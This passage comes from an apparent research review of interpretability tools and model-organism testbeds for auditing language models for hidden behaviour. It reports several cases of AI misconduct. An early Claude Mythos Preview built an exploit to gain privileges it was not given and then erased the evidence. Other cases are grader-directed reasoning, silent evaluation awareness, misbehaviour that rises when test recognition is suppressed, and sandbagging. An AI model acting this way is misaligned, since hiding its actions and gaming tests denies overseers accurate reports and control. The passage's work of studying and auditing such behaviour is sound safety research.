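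The agents took the tools' output into account, and it was sometimes useful, but it almost never contained the connection they needed. For edits that changed Gemma's behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's descriptions identified the edited feature as the cause in only 0.6% of cases. In one case, Gemma passed the name of the Twitch streamer "xqc" to a tool, having copied it from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that Gemma had chosen a celebrity and that changing the default would make no difference. The agent had answered correctly when it had only the conversation.

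Karvonen and colleagues think that planted behaviour is easier for these tools because it looks out of place. If a model is hiding a secret word, for example, an investigator can look for a concept that is active in the network but absent from the conversation. When a behaviour arises naturally, its cause is often already in the prompt, and it is hard to tell which part matters. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) similarly points out that a description that only summarises a conversation is enough to match an activation to the right conversation, so a high score on that task doesn't show that a tool reveals anything a reader of the transcript couldn't see.

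The experiment covers only some uses of interpretability. The agents could read activations but not change them, because changing them would come close to running the experiment whose result they had to predict. The tests also left out methods that trace circuits or weights, which might reveal causes more directly. Anyone with access to the model could find the answers by editing the prompt, but tools that examine a model's internals are most valuable when prompt edits can't provide the answer. Karvonen and colleagues accept this but regard failure on cases that can be checked as a bad sign for cases that can't.

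Defenders of these tools often say they are good for generating hypotheses, which people can then test in other ways. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which researchers had used natural-language autoencoders to find a possible cause of a model's strange behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. The published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time in every case, and usually much more often. In one case, a model ignored a faulty calculator and gave the right answer. Both Claude models' first guess was always the published cause, that the model had worked out the answer itself. The study covers only four cases, and explaining a behaviour that somebody has already noticed is easier than noticing it.

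### What internal evidence added in audits of Claude

The most direct use of internals on a commercial model is still the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 described earlier. Researchers suppressed the model's recognition of tests, and its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The negative result on reading activations has little bearing on this experiment, because the researchers changed the activations and observed what the model did. Without the intervention, they would have seen only the 0% rate. They also needed the behavioural test, because they could not have learned from the internals alone whether recognising tests affected the model's behaviour.

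Nobody can check the 8% against how the model would behave if it believed a situation was genuine. Models with known answers could help researchers calibrate such claims. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) does this with a model built to study awareness that a model doesn't put into words. The researchers give an activation oracle activations from three depths of the network and ask it whether the model believes it is in an evaluation or in deployment. They ask with the two options in both orders, in case the oracle tends to choose whichever comes last.

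More recent audits have relied on natural-language autoencoders, which have two parts trained together. One part produces a text description of an activation, and the other reconstructs the activation from that description alone. Training discourages descriptions that leave out too much, because they lead to poor reconstructions, but it doesn't reward descriptions for being true. The wording could therefore in principle convey something to the second part that differs from what a human reader would understand. Concept bottleneck models have the same weakness when a concept's score carries information beyond the concept itself.

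*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports two findings from Anthropic's audits. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview devised an exploit to gain privileges it hadn't been given, then removed the evidence. The autoencoder described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection, and parts of the exploit as deliberately innocuous-looking. The log already showed what the model had done, so the internal evidence mainly concerned its reasons for doing it.

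During the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor its output mentioned grading. Examining the model's internals was more informative here because the transcript showed no sign of such reasoning, but that also makes the finding harder to confirm. The evidence would be stronger if the researchers showed that suppressing the supposed thought about a grader changed what the model wrote.

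Orgad and colleagues count Anthropic's use of internal activations in a safety audit of Claude among the interpretability work that led to specific, well-supported actions. Karvonen and colleagues are more cautious about system cards, the reports that developers publish about a model's tests and risks. They note that in the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic applies tools that examine the model's internals to questions with no known answer, such as silent evaluation awareness (detecting a test without saying so), and hedges most of the examples. They add that auditors already suspect evaluation awareness and reasoning about graders before they start, so the tools support an existing hypothesis. Such support can still be useful, particularly when an intervention backs it up, but it gives much weaker assurance than finding a danger that nobody had thought of.

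### Whether planted behaviour is a fair test

Most of this evidence comes from "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave, usually in a short extra stage at the end of training. If that stage leaves unusual traces, auditors may be detecting those traces rather than the kind of behaviour they worry about. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Fornasiere and colleagues) investigates this by training the same behaviours into models with different methods.

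*The Model Organism Lottery* reports that how easily tools that examine a model's internals found a hidden behaviour depended strongly and unpredictably on how the model was trained, even among models that showed the behaviour equally often. Mixing examples of the bad behaviour into the main post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, fairly often made the behaviour harder to find than adding it afterwards. The mixed training is probably closer to how a real model would acquire a bad habit, or how somebody with access to the training data would plant one.

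Planting a behaviour can also damage the model, which makes the behaviour harder to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examines models that other researchers had trained to follow a hidden rule, for example about whether to buy a car. The original training used only one-word answers, and one of these models gave no reason when asked to explain its decision. Wang, Bau and Wallace retrained 80 such models by a method that preserved more of their general ability.

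They then looked for the rules with the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of a network into the words they would favour if they came from the last layer. The lens got better at revealing the rule in the models whose general ability improved most. In a separate set of 19 models, the lens's success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a general knowledge test. These are only correlations, but they suggest that a damaged test model can make a tool look worse than it is. Other models in the same set had the opposite problem, because their internal traces made the hidden behaviour obvious.

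Auditors may sometimes miss a planted behaviour because the model seldom shows it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour in more than half of its answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than the unmodified Qwen3-14B. Only seven passed. This doesn't directly undermine AuditBench's main results, which come from versions built on a larger model.

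*Lessons from building a model organism testbed* concludes that another collection of deceptive models was too toy-like for the results to carry over even to current leading models. Scores from auditing games are therefore more useful for comparing tools on similar models than for estimating how often an audit would catch a real problem.

Even if the scores did carry over, a search that found nothing would be only weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour. On the hardest AuditBench models, the average run succeeded 22.2% of the time. If an auditor with that success rate finds nothing, the earlier calculation for clean searches lowers a 10% chance of hidden behaviour only to 8%. With the best tool's overall success rate of 58%, the chance falls to about 4.5%.

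Both figures hold only if the auditor never raises a false alarm. AuditBench can't test this, because every model in it has a planted behaviour and the agent always submits ten guesses. The sandbagging game did include honest models, and in the first phase the blue team accused all of them of sandbagging.
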